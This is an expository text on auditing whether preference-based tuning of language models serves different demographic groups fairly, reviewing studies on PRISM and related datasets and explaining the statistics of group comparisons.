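| Study | Groups | Kind of group | Rules compared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chakraborty and colleagues | Users whom GPT-4 played | Constructed preference profiles | Pooling, max-min |
| *SharedRep-RLHF* | Formulas for style and correctness | Constructed preference profiles | Max-min with separate or shared reward models |
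| Ramesh and colleagues | Five countries | Countries | Average loss, worst-group loss |
| Srewa and colleagues, 2025 | Countries in GlobalOpinionQA | Countries | Average, minimum, maximum, adaptive |
| Srewa and colleagues, *APPA* | Countries, and US groups in OpinionQA | Countries and real demographic groups | Average, minimum, adaptive |

None of the five compares the average, max-min and Nash rules on PRISM, DICES or Community Alignment, and none tests the Nash rule on any other dataset. Their evidence that max-min or adaptive weighting helps a demographic group therefore comes from the OpinionQA part of *APPA*, which measures predicted survey answers rather than satisfaction with a chatbot's replies.

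An auditor could run a first version of the missing comparison without tuning any language model. For example, the auditor could use data from some of the roughly 300 people in PRISM's British sample to train one reward model for each of three age groups, then normalise the rewards. One language model would write 16 replies to each of a set of new prompts. For a given set of group weights, the auditor would pick the reply with the highest weighted reward for each prompt and calculate each group's average score.

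Repeating this over many sets of weights gives a list of possible outcomes, and each rule selects the one it ranks highest. All the rules choose from the same replies, so none of them benefits from stronger tuning. New participants from each age group would then compare the selected replies, because about 100 people per group is little data for a reward model and the lowest of several noisy scores tends to be below its true value.

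## Changing whose feedback counts and measuring the effect on everyone else

A group can also lose because too few of its members supplied feedback. To test for this, an auditor keeps the aggregation rule and training method fixed and changes only the panel of people who supply the feedback. The auditor then measures how well the resulting model suits people outside the panel, who make up nearly all of the model's users.

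### Model rankings by region

Who sits on the panel matters only if groups prefer different models. To examine whether they do, Kirk and colleagues ranked PRISM's 21 models separately for participants from different regions. They used 6,669 opening turns from 1,246 people, selected so that each person had equal numbers of unguided, values-guided and controversy-guided conversations.

The average participant rated only 14 of the models, so the ranking method had to work with missing ratings. One can picture the method as a community that uses one model and repeatedly considers a randomly chosen rival. The community switches with a probability equal to the rival's share of wins in direct comparisons between the two. A model's score is the share of time the community would spend using it in the long run.

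Google's PaLM 2 ranked four places lower among Americans than it did overall. Llama 7B ranked seven places lower among participants from Asia, and Mistral 7B ranked seven places higher among those from Africa. But only 60 of PRISM's participants were born in Asia and 118 in Africa, 91 of them in South Africa. A random sample of 50 people provides only about seven comparisons for each pair of models, and a sample of 100 about 14. When Kirk and colleagues drew random samples of 100 from all the participants, collective preference was spread fairly evenly over the top ten models. Llama 7B's drop among 60 people is therefore weak evidence about Asia, though it suggests that a small panel could easily pick a different winner.

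The rankings also varied by subject. Zephyr 7B, a small open model, did well in controversial conversations but not in unguided ones, while Claude 2 did the reverse. Kirk and colleagues then applied their method to data from Chatbot Arena, a public website where visitors compare models, and found that OpenAI's GPT models did significantly worse in PRISM than in Chatbot Arena. This comparison can't isolate the effect of changing the people, because the two datasets also differ in their prompts and incentives.

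### Letting one group choose for another

Kirk and colleagues write that, ideally, one would train a model on each panel's feedback and measure how it affects other groups. They approximated this by letting each panel pick its favourite from the 21 existing models and imposing that model on everyone else.

The researchers used seven sampling schemes. In four, they drew 10, 20, 50 or 100 people at random from a representative national sample. In the other three, they drew 100 people from only the men, only the white participants or only those aged 45 and over. They repeated the random draws for each scheme and measured the outcome for the whole national sample, for people who weren't male, for people who weren't white and for people under 45. They did this separately for the US and the UK. The national samples, which were balanced to match the census, contain 230 of the 386 Americans recruited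 and 243 of the 341 Britons. The paper's appendix swaps the two recruitment totals in its text but gives them correctly in its table. White people were still over-represented in the American sample after balancing.

The researchers measured welfare, their word for how well the imposed model matches a population's preferences, in two ways. Let $r_{ji}$ be the average rating, from 1 to 100, that participant $j$ gave model $i$ in opening turns. For a population $p$, the first measure is

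$$\text{MeanRating}(p, i) = \frac{1}{|p_i|}\sum_{j \in p_i} r_{ji}$$

where $p_i$ contains the members of $p$ who saw model $i$. The other measure, MeanChoice, replaces $r_{ji}$ with the share of a participant's conversations in which they rated model $i$ highest, counting only conversations that included it. Each panel picked its model by the same measure that the researchers later used to score the outcome.

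Because the panels are random, each scheme produces a range of outcomes, which Kirk and colleagues compared using first-order stochastic dominance. Let $F(t)$ be the probability that a scheme produces welfare of $t$ or less. Scheme A dominates scheme B if $F_A(t) \le F_B(t)$ for every $t$, which means A is at least as likely as B to exceed any given level of welfare. Suppose A leads to a model with welfare of 70 in 80% of draws and one with welfare of 60 in the rest, while B leads to each of them half the time. Then A dominates B. If B occasionally led to a model with welfare of 75, A would no longer dominate it, even if A still had the higher average.

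Larger representative panels appeared to dominate smaller ones. Only about six people in a panel of ten have rated any given model, compared with about 63 in a panel of 100, so a small panel can easily pick a model that a few members happened to like. Panels drawn from a single group tended to leave people outside that group worse off. For the US population as a whole, a representative panel of 100 people dominated a panel of 100 men.

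A less expected result was that a panel of 100 white people appeared to choose better for the US population as a whole than a representative panel of 100 people. However, non-white people were worse off when the white panel chose.

An invented example shows how both can be true. Suppose 65% of a population is white and the choice is between two models.

| Model | White people's rating | Non-white people's rating | Population average |
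|---|---|---|---|
| X | 72 | 60 | 67.8 |
| Y | 68 | 66 | 67.3 |

On average, a white panel rates X 4 points higher than Y, so it nearly always picks X, which also has the slightly higher population average. A representative panel rates X only half a point higher on average, so sampling noise makes it pick Y almost half the time. Each time it picks Y instead of X, the population average falls by 0.5 points and the non-white average rises by 6.

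In this example, enlarging the representative panel would hurt non-white people, because a bigger panel would pick X more reliably. A representative panel that picks by average rating applies the size-weighted average rule, which gives a minority no protection beyond its share of the votes. Kirk and colleagues don't establish that this mechanism produced their result, but their finding is a real case of a population average hiding a minority's loss.

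The highest MeanChoice in the US was 45%, so even the most popular model was chosen less than half the time when shown with other models, usually three of them. A model chosen at random would get about 25%. The winner's share could only be lower in a contest with all 20 rivals at once. People who chose another model may still have liked the winner, for example if they rated it 85 and the other model 90.

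The results were qualitatively similar in the UK and when the researchers filled in the missing ratings with statistical estimates. MeanChoice and MeanRating also broadly agreed, so the findings are unlikely to depend on how people used the slider.

Kirk and colleagues also warn that their samples are too small to represent features they didn't balance, and that a group's members may favour a model because of what they asked about. The people who chose the model also overlapped with the people whose welfare counted. Drawing 100 times with replacement from 230 people yields about 81 different people, so a representative panel contained roughly a third of the population it was choosing for. Part of its advantage may come from picking and scoring models on the same ratings. Splitting each national sample in half, with one half choosing and the other being scored, would remove that part of the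 advantage.

The experiment also involved no training, so it shows only what happens when one group chooses among 2023 models that other people had already tuned. If a new model had been tuned on the group's feedback, the tuning might have amplified the group's preferences and affected outsiders more, or it might have changed the model very little.

### Tuning models on one group's ratings

Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) trained separate models in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety*. They recruited 1,095 people in the US and Germany, each of whom rated five responses to gender-related prompts. Participants used a five-point scale to show how far they agreed that each response was toxic, emotionally aware, sensitive, stereotypically biased and helpful. This gave 27,375 ratings of 1,761 prompt–response pairs, with about three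 raters per pair. All participants rated responses from the same pool, so the groups didn't choose different topics.

The responses came from an open model without safety filtering. The researchers had told the model to write some of them as an empathetic person or as someone who believes in patriarchy. The participants disagreed about 85% of the pairs.

Ali and colleagues first estimated how ratings differed between groups. Men rated responses 18% less toxic than women did, and Black participants rated them 44% higher on emotional awareness than white participants did. In the results section, conservatives rated responses 27% higher on emotional awareness and 27.9% higher on sensitivity than liberals did, but the abstract gives 27.9% as the figure for emotional awareness.

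These percentages come from odds ratios, so they don't measure how much higher or lower the ratings were. If white participants agreed that a response was emotionally aware in 40% of their ratings, raising the odds by 44% would bring that share to 49%. Similarly, if women rated a response as toxic 40% of the time, lowering the odds by 18% would give about 35% for men. These differences between groups are moderate, and members of the same group also disagreed with one another. For toxicity ratings, Krippendorff's alpha within the groups ranged from 0.33 for conservatives to 0.44 for Black participants.

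The researchers then used DPO to tune seven open models, with 1 to 14 billion parameters, on each group's ratings. The two groups in each comparison contributed the same number of ratings. Because only 138 participants were Black, each model in the ethnic comparison learned from at most 690 ratings. GPT-4o-mini scored the tuned models' responses for toxicity on a scale from 0 to 1 and for emotional awareness as 0 or 1. The table shows how much the two groups' own ratings differed, and the pooled difference between the models tuned on those ratings.

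| Groups compared | Measure | Odds of a higher rating from the first group | Tuned model's score, first group minus second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women and men | Toxicity | 22% higher | −0.035 |
| Liberals and conservatives | Emotional awareness | 21% lower | +0.049 |
| White and Black participants | Emotional awareness | 30% lower | +0.046 |

All three differences were statistically significant, and Ali and colleagues describe them as consistent across the seven models. Because emotional awareness is a yes-or-no score, a difference of 0.049 means that GPT-4o-mini classified about five more responses in every hundred as emotionally aware. The paper's introduction gives slightly different values of 5.0, 4.7 and 3.4 percentage points. Tuning on a group's emotional-awareness ratings had no significant effect on toxicity, and the models tuned on women's and men's toxicity ratings did not differ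 in emotional awareness.

In every comparison, the model tuned on ratings from the group that judged the original responses more strictly scored better. Conservatives and Black participants saw more emotional awareness in the original responses, yet GPT-4o-mini gave the models tuned on their ratings lower scores for it. One possible reason is that lenient raters approve of mediocre responses, which the model then learns to imitate. Another is that the groups mean different things by emotional awareness, and GPT-4o-mini's scores are closer to what white liberals mean by it. If the first explanation is right, the model tuned on Black participants' ratings may be worse for everyone, but if the second is right, Black users might prefer it.

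The experiment can't separate these explanations. The researchers checked GPT-4o-mini against two human experts on 50 responses and found 85% agreement, but they didn't check whether it agreed equally well with each group of participants.

### How the ratings were combined

In another experiment, Ali and colleagues kept all the raters and changed only how they handled disagreement about toxicity.

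| Ratings used for tuning | Labels per response | Change in toxicity from the untuned model |
|---|---|---|
| Every rating, kept separate | About 3 | −0.242 |
| The average, rounded to the nearest category | 1 | −0.229 |
| The majority's rating | 1 | −0.158 |
| One rater's rating | 1 | −0.146 |
| Only unanimous ratings | 1, for about 15% of responses | −0.039 |

Ali and colleagues emphasise that keeping every rating reduced toxicity 53% more than majority vote did, and they argue that majority voting suppresses minority perspectives. The 53% is correct, but keeping every rating also made the training set about three times as large. Averaging the ratings is a fairer comparison with majority vote, because both leave one label per response. Averaging achieved most of the gain, so the larger training set probably isn't the main reason for it.

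Majority vote is also a poor summary of so few ratings. With three raters and five categories, all three can easily choose different answers, in which case the researchers broke the tie at random. That may be why majority vote did hardly better than using a single rater's label.

The strong result for averaging weakens the argument about minorities, because an average uses every rating but still merges dissenters' ratings into one label, much as pooling does. The experiment therefore supports keeping the information in a five-point scale, but it doesn't show that the tuned model preserved a minority's view or that any group preferred the less toxic responses.

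Some technical choices affected toxicity more than who did the rating. Converting the five-point scale to a yes-or-no label made the drop in toxicity 0.044 smaller, more than the 0.035 difference between women's and men's ratings. When the researchers tuned for low toxicity and emotional awareness together, DPO lowered toxicity by 0.159 and GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method, by only 0.020.

### Influence and satisfaction

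Ali and colleagues measured influence, which is how much a group's feedback changes the model's behaviour. To find out who loses when a panel changes, an auditor needs to measure satisfaction instead, which is how much the group's members like that behaviour.

An auditor could tune one model on group A's ratings and another on group B's, then show both models' answers to new members of each group.

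| Panel | Toxicity score | Group A's satisfaction | Group B's satisfaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| Group B | 0.26 | 0.64 | 0.62 |

The models' toxicity differs by 0.06 whichever group is considered, but the loss from being left off the panel depends on the group. Group A loses 0.06 when B's ratings decide, while group B loses 0.12 when A's do. Influence can also be large without either group losing much, for example if the panels lead to different writing styles that both groups find equally acceptable.

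A group may be better off with a model tuned on another group's feedback. If group B supplied only a few hundred careless ratings, its members might prefer the model tuned on group A's. That would be a reason to collect more and better feedback from group B, which could still gain from being on the panel.

PRISM's welfare experiment measures satisfaction but not the effect of training, and the experiment by Ali and colleagues has the reverse limitation. An auditor could combine the two at low cost by training one reward model on the choices of 80 white Americans from PRISM and another on the same number of comparisons from a representative panel of 80. The auditor would then compare how accurately the two models predict the choices of non-white Americans who were on neither panel. This wouldn't test a finished language model, but it would measure the outcome using the choices of people outside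 the panel.

### Drawing raters by lottery

If the composition of a panel matters, a developer could try to make it resemble the population. Sana, Wu and Wells (2026) tested this on PRISM in *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF*. They used sortition, the kind of lottery used to choose members of citizens' assemblies.

They set quotas to match US adults on ethnicity, religion, marital status, education, employment, gender and age. Each category's share of the panel could be up to a tenth larger or smaller than its share of the population. The largest panel that met all the quotas had 145 people, out of 1,394 with usable preferences.

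Many panels can satisfy the quotas. The lottery chooses among them with probabilities that make the lowest chance of selection for any rater as high as possible, then the next lowest, and so on. Two people with the same attributes have the same chance.

Sana and colleagues used the lottery in two ways. For the hard panel, they drew 145 people once and trained only on their comparisons. For the soft panel, they kept everyone and weighted each rater by their chance of selection. Let $\pi_i$ be rater $i$'s chance, $L_i$ the average training loss on that rater's comparisons and $k$ the panel size. For a randomly drawn hard panel $S$,

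$$\mathbb{E}_S\left[\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i \in S} L_i\right] = \frac{1}{k}\sum_i \pi_i L_i$$

The right-hand side is the soft panel's training loss, so the soft panel represents the average of all the panels the lottery could have drawn. Because $L_i$ is an average, raters who made many comparisons don't get more weight.

For comparison, the researchers tuned one model on all PRISM comparisons without weighting them and another on PRISM's census-balanced US sample. They used DPO for the same number of training steps in every run, starting from Llama models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters.

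They judged the results against a "constitution" of 75 principles that about 1,000 American adults had proposed and voted on in an earlier project. GPT-5.2 wrote 40 questions for each principle, and the models answered all 3,000. GPT-5.2 then ranked the answers to each question five times, with the answers shown in random order. The table shows the results for the 8-billion-parameter model. A model's score is the average number of the other four models it beat.

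| Feedback used | Raters | Comparisons | Score, 0–4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard panel | 145 | 5,737 | 2.46 |
| PRISM's US sample | 230 | 9,541 | 2.12 |
| Soft panel | 1,394 | 57,750 | 2.01 |
| All of PRISM, unweighted | 1,394 | 57,750 | 1.93 |
| None (untuned model) | – | – | 1.49 |

The order was the same for all three model sizes. In direct comparisons at the largest size, the hard panel's model beat the full pool's model 61.8% of the time, and the soft panel's model beat it 52.0% of the time.

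Sana and colleagues conclude that a representative panel moves a model towards the values of a representative public. But the soft and hard panels have the same demographic target, so if representativeness were the main cause, they should have improved the model by similar amounts. The soft panel's win rate was only 2 points above the 50% expected by chance, while the hard panel's was nearly 12 points above. Even the soft panel's gain may not come from demographics, because that panel also gave every rater an equal voice before applying the weights, and the paper doesn't describe the same correction for the full pool.

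Much of the hard panel's advantage may come from the small size of its dataset. With equal training steps, training went through the full dataset twice but the hard panel's comparisons about 20 times. Sana and colleagues found that training on the smaller datasets also changed the models' parameters more. When they shortened the training to make the changes equal in size, the order stayed the same and the gaps shrank only slightly. Larger parameter changes alone are therefore less likely to explain the hard panel's advantage, but its comparisons were still repeated about 12 times.

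The researchers did not tune a control model on feedback from 145 people drawn at random from PRISM without quotas. They also drew only one hard panel, so its members may have been a lucky selection. Their confidence intervals account for variation in the rankings but not in which panel the lottery draws. Comparing models tuned on several panels drawn with quotas and several drawn without would show how much the quotas contribute.

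Only 56 of the panel's 145 members came from PRISM's US study, and 27 came from the UK. The panel matched American proportions for age or religion partly by using people from other countries, yet it beat the sample of 230 people recruited in the US. That result is hard to explain if the evaluation mainly rewards American values. A more ordinary possibility is that the 145 panellists' comparisons happened to favour the kind of answer GPT-5.2 rates highly.

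Sana and colleagues gave each model a single score for following a constitution that reflects what the participating public broadly agreed on. They didn't measure how well the models served any particular demographic group. If most Americans support a principle and most members of a religious minority oppose it, a model that follows it gets a higher score and serves that minority worse. The study therefore can't show whether quotas help the groups that PRISM's full pool under-represents. Researchers could test this directly by recruiting members of those groups to compare the hard-panel model's answers with the full-pool model's.

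## Telling a group's loss from noise and from differences in topic

One group may score lower than another because the model serves it worse, because of who happened to be sampled, or, when people write their own prompts, because its members ask for more of the things the model does badly. Statistics can show how much of the gap sampling could explain. Separating how the model treats a group from which topics the group chooses depends more on how the researchers collected the data.

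### The analysis, step by step

An auditor should choose the groups, the metric and the smallest gap that would matter before looking at any scores. Kirk and colleagues note that they could have divided PRISM's participants in endless ways, and that another division might have given very different results. An auditor who tries three age bands, then six, then age combined with gender will probably find a large gap somewhere, even if the model serves everyone equally well.

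The auditor next estimates how much the gap would change with a different sample of people, for example by using the bootstrap. The auditor randomly draws as many raters from each group as it contains, allowing repeats, keeps all of each drawn rater's comparisons, and recalculates the gap. After a few thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the recalculated gaps form an interval. Resampling single comparisons instead of whole raters would make the interval too narrow, because one person's choices tend to resemble each other. With 20 comparisons per rater and a within-rater correlation of 0.05, a supposed 95% interval made that way would contain the true gap only about 84% of the time.

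If the groups judged different but overlapping items, a multilevel model like those for DICES can also allow for some items being harder than others. For a reward model, it could take the form

$$\log\frac{P(\text{correct}_{ij})}{1-P(\text{correct}_{ij})} = \alpha + \beta g_i + u_i + v_j$$

where $g_i$ is 1 if rater $i$ belongs to the group and 0 otherwise, $u_i$ is how predictable that rater's choices are, $v_j$ is how easy item $j$ is, and $\beta$ is the gap between the groups in log odds. The model has to treat the $u_i$ as random variation around each group's level. If every rater gets a separate constant with no restriction, those constants absorb the gap and nobody can estimate $\beta$.

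Standardising each person's ratings to an average of zero can also hide a group's loss. Kirk and colleagues describe two participants, one of whom rates everything much lower. That person may be a pessimist, or may belong to a community that all the models serve badly, and standardising removes the difference in both cases. It hardly changed the ranking of PRISM's 21 models, so it does little harm when finding which model people like best, but standardised ratings can't show whether a group likes all the models less.

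The auditor then has to correct for the number of tests. If there are no real differences, 20 independent tests at the 5% level have a 64% chance of producing at least one significant result. Bonferroni's method divides the 5% level by the number of tests, so each of the 20 would need a p-value below 0.0025. Holm's method applies that threshold to the smallest p-value, divides 5% by 19 for the next smallest and by 18 for the one after, and stops at the first failure. It gives the same protection against false positives as Bonferroni's method and never finds fewer differences. With ten groups, comparing each group with everyone else takes ten tests, while comparing every pair takes 45.

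The report should give an interval for each gap as well as for each group's score. Suppose a reward model's accuracy is 70% for one group and 65% for another, each with a standard error of 1.5 points. The 95% interval for the gap runs from 0.8 to 9.2 points, which excludes zero. A reader who saw only the groups' own intervals, 67.1–72.9% and 62.1–67.9%, might conclude from their overlap that there is no clear difference. If the interval for the gap instead ran from −2 to 12 points, the gap would not be statistically significant, but this would be poor evidence that the model serves the groups equally.

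### How many raters a comparison needs

Statistical power is the probability that a test will detect a real difference of a given size. Researchers usually aim for at least 80%. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (Card, Henderson and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a population in which 65% of people prefer one of two dialogue systems. A sample of 100 people would show a significant preference more than 80% of the time, but a sample of 25 would do so only about 30% of the time.

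Gaps between groups are often smaller than that and need far more data. Suppose a reward model ranks 55% of one group's choices correctly and 50% of another's. For a two-sided test at the 5% level with 80% power, the number of independent comparisons needed from each group is

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\big[0.55 \times 0.45 + 0.50 \times 0.50\big]}{(0.55 - 0.50)^2} \approx 1{,}560$$

where 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level and 0.84 from the 80% power. Detecting a gap half as large would take about four times as many.

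In practice, each rater makes several comparisons, which aren't independent. The within-rater correlation $\rho$ is the share of the variation in correct and incorrect rankings that comes from lasting differences between raters. When accuracy is near 50%, a $\rho$ of 0.05 means that raters' true accuracies have a standard deviation of about 11 points. If each rater makes $m$ comparisons, the total number needed grows by a factor of $1 + (m-1)\rho$. With $m = 20$ and $\rho = 0.05$, the factor is 1.95, so each group needs about 3,040 comparisons from 152 raters.

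Collecting more comparisons from each rater soon stops helping much. With 100 comparisons each, a group would still need about 93 raters, and no number of comparisons could reduce that below 78. The number of raters needed also depends heavily on $\rho$, which the auditor has to estimate from a pilot study or similar data. If $\rho$ were 0.2, each group would need about 374 raters with 20 comparisons each. A Bonferroni correction for 20 tests would raise the original 152 raters to about 290.

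For designs that the formula doesn't cover, Card and colleagues recommend simulation. The auditor assumes a gap and how much raters and prompts vary, generates thousands of artificial datasets of the planned size, and runs the planned test on each. Power is the share of datasets in which the test finds a significant gap in the assumed direction. They advise trying a range of assumptions before the study and warn against calculating power afterwards from the observed gap.

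Measuring a shortfall can take less data, because the auditor tests two models on the same group's choices. Only the choices that one model ranks correctly and the other doesn't reveal a difference between them. If the models disagree about 20% of the choices, about 625 independent comparisons are enough to detect a 5-point shortfall. The auditor also needs more comparisons if each rater supplies several of them.

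### The gaps PRISM can detect

PRISM's largest groups have many more than 152 people, but it has only 122 Black participants, 106 participants aged 65 or over and 31 Muslims. A small group's size matters less when the comparison group is large. Under the same assumptions, a group of about 83 would be enough to detect a 5-point gap with PRISM's 969 white participants.

The table gives the smallest gap in accuracy that an auditor could detect with 80% power, assuming accuracy near 50% and a within-rater correlation of 0.05. Most participants have six opening turns, which contain up to 36 pairs, but these pairs are not all independent because someone who ranks A above B and B above C has also ranked A above C. Counting 20 comparisons per person is therefore optimistic, and counting one per conversation is cautious.

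| Groups compared | Participants | Detectable gap, 20 comparisons each | Detectable gap, 6 comparisons each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women and men | 718 and 757 | 2.3 points | 3.3 points |
| Black and white | 122 and 969 | 4.2 points | 6.1 points |
| Aged 65 or over and aged 25–34 | 106 and 454 | 4.7 points | 6.9 points |
| Born in Asia and born in the US | 60 and 338 | 6.1 points | 9.0 points |
| Muslim and Christian | 31 and 487 | 8.1 points | 11.8 points |
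| Non-binary people and women | 21 and 718 | 9.7 points | 14.2 points |

These figures are slightly too low, because 104 of the 1,500 participants filled in the survey but held no conversations. They also assume a single test. PRISM is therefore large enough to detect moderate gaps between its biggest groups, but for its smallest religious and gender groups, "no significant difference" does not rule out a serious loss.

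Significant gaps found in small samples also tend to be too large. Suppose the true gap is 5 points and an auditor has 30 raters per group, each with 20 comparisons. The standard error of the gap is about 4 points, so only a measured gap of at least 7.9 points would be significant. The auditor would find such a gap, in the right direction, about 24% of the time, and those gaps would average about 10 points, twice the true size. Card and colleagues warn that significant results from small samples are also more likely to point in the wrong direction.

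### Why the lowest score is too low

Audits often single out the group with the lowest score. Suppose a reward model has a true accuracy of 65% for each of ten groups, and each group's estimate has a standard error of 3 points. On average, the lowest of the ten estimates will be about 60.4% and the highest about 69.6%, a gap of about 9 points that comes entirely from noise.

An ordinary 95% interval doesn't solve this, because it is valid only if the auditor chose the group before seeing the results. In about 22% of such audits, the lowest group's interval would lie entirely below 65%, compared with 2.5% for a group chosen in advance. The bias also grows with the number of groups. With 50 groups instead of ten, the lowest estimate would average about 58.3%, so worst-group scores from studies with different numbers of groups aren't comparable.

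Small groups are the most likely to have the lowest score by chance. If nine groups have standard errors of 2 points and one small group has a standard error of 6, the small group will score lowest about 31% of the time even when all ten true accuracies are equal. It will score highest just as often, but an audit for losses will report only the low scores.

One remedy is to split the raters at random into two halves, choose the lowest-scoring group using the first half, and measure its accuracy using the second. In the example with ten equal groups, the second measurement would average 65%, the true accuracy. But halving the sample raises the standard error of each group's score from 3 points to about 4.2, so the auditor is more likely to choose the wrong group. If the budget allows, the auditor can avoid this loss of precision by using all the raters to choose the group, then recruiting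 new members of that group for the second measurement.

Another remedy is partial pooling, which moves each group's estimate towards the average of all groups, and moves the least certain estimates furthest. If $x_g$ is a group's measured score, $\bar{x}$ the overall average, $\text{SE}_g$ the group's standard error and $\tau$ the estimated spread of the groups' true scores, the pooled estimate is

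$$\hat{x}_g = w_g x_g + (1-w_g)\,\bar{x}, \qquad w_g = \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2 + \text{SE}_g^2}$$

When the scores vary no more than expected from their standard errors, as in the example, $\tau$ is close to zero and every estimate moves almost to 65%. If $\tau$ were 3 points, a group with a measured accuracy of 60% and a standard error of 3 points would have a pooled estimate of 62.5%.

Partial pooling reduces false alarms, but it can hide a real loss in a small group. Suppose the model ranks 55% of a group's choices correctly, and the group's standard error is 6 points. With the same $\tau$, its pooled estimate would average 63%. Auditors who use this method should report the original score and the number of raters next to the pooled estimate. If the two numbers would lead to different decisions, the group needs more raters.

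### How many people should judge each item

The number of people who judge each item can matter as much as the total number of judgements. Homan, Korn and colleagues (2024) studied this in *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?*, using a simulator fitted to existing sets of human ratings, including two large sets about toxic and offensive content with five raters per item. One simulated model gave ratings from the same distribution as people did, and a second gave distorted ratings. The researchers then checked how much data it took to show that the first model was better.

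Five to ten ratings per item weren't enough for many common metrics. With 1,000 items, it took at least 25 raters per item to get a significant result for mean absolute error, which measures how far a model's average rating of an item is from people's average. That is at least 25,000 human ratings, more than most test sets contain. For a fixed total number of ratings, collecting as many as 100 per item was sometimes better than adding items.

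When the metric only counted which model came closer to the human average on each item, adding items helped more than adding raters. A small change in an item's average changes the mean absolute error but rarely changes which model is closer.

To count how often a pooled label overrides a group's majority, an auditor needs many members of that group to rate every item, and even DICES-350 has only 13 to 25 raters per ethnic group after filtering. To estimate a per-group win rate, the auditor can use more prompts and collect fewer judgements on each. Sampling several responses to each prompt also helps, because a model may answer the same prompt well once and badly the next time.

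The number of raters needed depends on how large a difference the auditor wants to detect, so twenty-five is not a general threshold. Homan and colleagues also treated each rating as independent of the person who gave it. With a fixed panel such as DICES-350's, adding conversations would not make up for an unusually strict set of raters. An auditor with data like this can use the pigeonhole bootstrap, which resamples raters and conversations separately.

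### People who contradict themselves

Some noise comes from people giving different scores to identical responses. Kirk and colleagues found 44 cases in which a PRISM participant received identical responses to a prompt, usually from two versions of the same model. The participant's scores differed by a median of 1 point and a mean of 5.8, so they suggest treating scores within 5 to 10 points of each other as a tie. In the 40 cases where different participants rated the same response to the same prompt, the highest and lowest scores were 35 points apart on average. Imprecise use of the slider therefore explains little of the disagreement between people in these cases, though the sample is small and includes many simple greetings.

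Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that inconsistency in PRISM is a much more serious problem. They found 683 pairs of very similar prompts from the same participant. In 136 of these pairs (20%), the participant's scores differed by at least 15 points. From the 136, they selected the 44 in which the prompt, response and model were identical. (These are not the 44 cases that Kirk and colleagues found.) In the other 92, at least one of the three differed, so a different score may have been justified.

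Scores in the 44 strictest cases differed by 35 points on average. One person gave the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" scores of 10, 50 and 100. The researchers classified 25 of the cases as "non-attitudes", answers from people with no real preference, and 14 as preferences people formed on the spot.

Ghafouri and colleagues included only cases in which the scores differed by at least 15 points, so these cases don't show how often people contradict themselves. To calculate a rate, they would also have to count otherwise identical cases with closer scores. The 57% labelled non-attitudes is therefore a share of the selected contradictions and can't be used to estimate the share of PRISM's ratings that are meaningless. The paper also gives a mean difference of 23.7 points across all 683 pairs. Since 547 of those pairs differ by less than 15 points, the other 136 would have to differ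 by nearly 59 points on average, which is hard to reconcile with 35 in the strictest cases.

Inconsistency matters to an audit if it is more common in one group than in another. Suppose a reward model correctly predicts 70% of the settled preferences in each of two groups, and raters occasionally choose the wrong response by accident. If one group repeats its choices 90% of the time and the other 80%, the measured accuracies will be about 67.9% and 65.5%, a gap of 2.4 points that comes entirely from the difference in consistency.

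Some evidence suggests that this isn't a large problem. Ghafouri and colleagues also studied PluriHarms, in which 100 people rated how harmful prompts were, and found that demographic and other personal traits explained almost none of the variation in how inconsistent the raters were. They say they can't rule out small effects, and these could still matter when the gap between groups is only 2 or 3 points.

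Removing inconsistent raters can bias the results. In PluriHarms, people with above-median inconsistency rated prompts about 13 points less harmful on a 100-point scale. The scale may explain part of this gap, because someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. Removing highly inconsistent raters changed the majority's verdict on 18.6% of prompts. An auditor who removes such raters should report how many came from each group and the results with and without them.

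Measuring inconsistency directly is better, and auditors could copy the design of *IMPACTeen* (2026), a dataset about manipulation and persuasion in teenagers' communication. Each annotator labelled 30 texts, then 174 or 175 others, and then the original 30 again without access to the earlier answers. With repeated items, an auditor can calculate how often each group's members make the same choice again and check whether a difference in consistency could explain the gap.

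### When groups ask about different things

More raters make the estimate of a gap more precise, but they don't remove the effect of topic. Suppose two groups both use a chatbot for practical help and to discuss politics, but in different proportions. The table gives their average satisfaction, from 0 to 100.

| Topic | Share of group A's prompts | Share of group B's prompts | Group A's satisfaction | Group B's satisfaction |
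|---|---|---|---|---|
| Practical help | 75% | 25% | 80 | 78 |
| Politics | 25% | 75% | 60 | 54 |
| All prompts | 100% | 100% | 75 | 60 |

Group B is 15 points less satisfied overall, but only 2 points less satisfied with practical help and 6 points less with politics. If both groups had asked about each topic equally often, the gap would have been 4 points (70 − 66). Most of the 15-point gap therefore comes from group B asking more often about a subject that the model handles badly for everyone.

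Both gaps are worth reporting because they measure different things. The 15-point gap shows that the model is less useful to group B for what its members want, which is a loss even if nobody treats them differently. A developer could reduce it by improving the model's political answers. The 4-point gap is the difference in the groups' satisfaction with answers on the same topic. To reduce it, a developer would need to look at what group B dislikes about those answers. An auditor shouldn't also adjust for features of the response, such as whether the model refused. If the model refused group B's political questions more often, that adjustment would hide part of the group's loss.

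Demographic groups in PRISM tended to discuss different topics. Kirk and colleagues sorted 70% of the opening prompts into 22 topics, then ran a regression for each topic to test whether gender, age, ethnicity, religion and region of birth predicted who raised it. The regressions accounted for the type of conversation and for each person having several conversations. At the 1% level, 11% of the coefficients were significant, compared with the roughly 1% expected by chance. Women and non-binary people discussed gender and LGBTQ+ issues more than men, older people discussed elections and travel more than younger people, and Black participants discussed climate change less than white participants.

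PRISM balances the three conversation types in its model rankings, which removes some variation but doesn't stop people from choosing different topics within a type. It also identifies 273 clusters of closely matching prompts, 84% of which were at least as demographically mixed as chance would predict. But the clusters contained fewer than four prompts on average, so they covered about 1,000 of the 8,011 opening prompts, and most prompts had no close match.

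The most direct check compared men's and women's average scores for each of the 462 combinations of 22 topics and 21 models. Even if the ratings were spread evenly, each combination would have at most about 49, or roughly 24 from each gender. The 31 Muslim participants would supply about one rating per combination. Kirk and colleagues urge caution even about the comparison by gender, which is the largest demographic division in the data. These checks make it less likely that topic explains every difference in PRISM, but they can't remove its effect from a small group's score.

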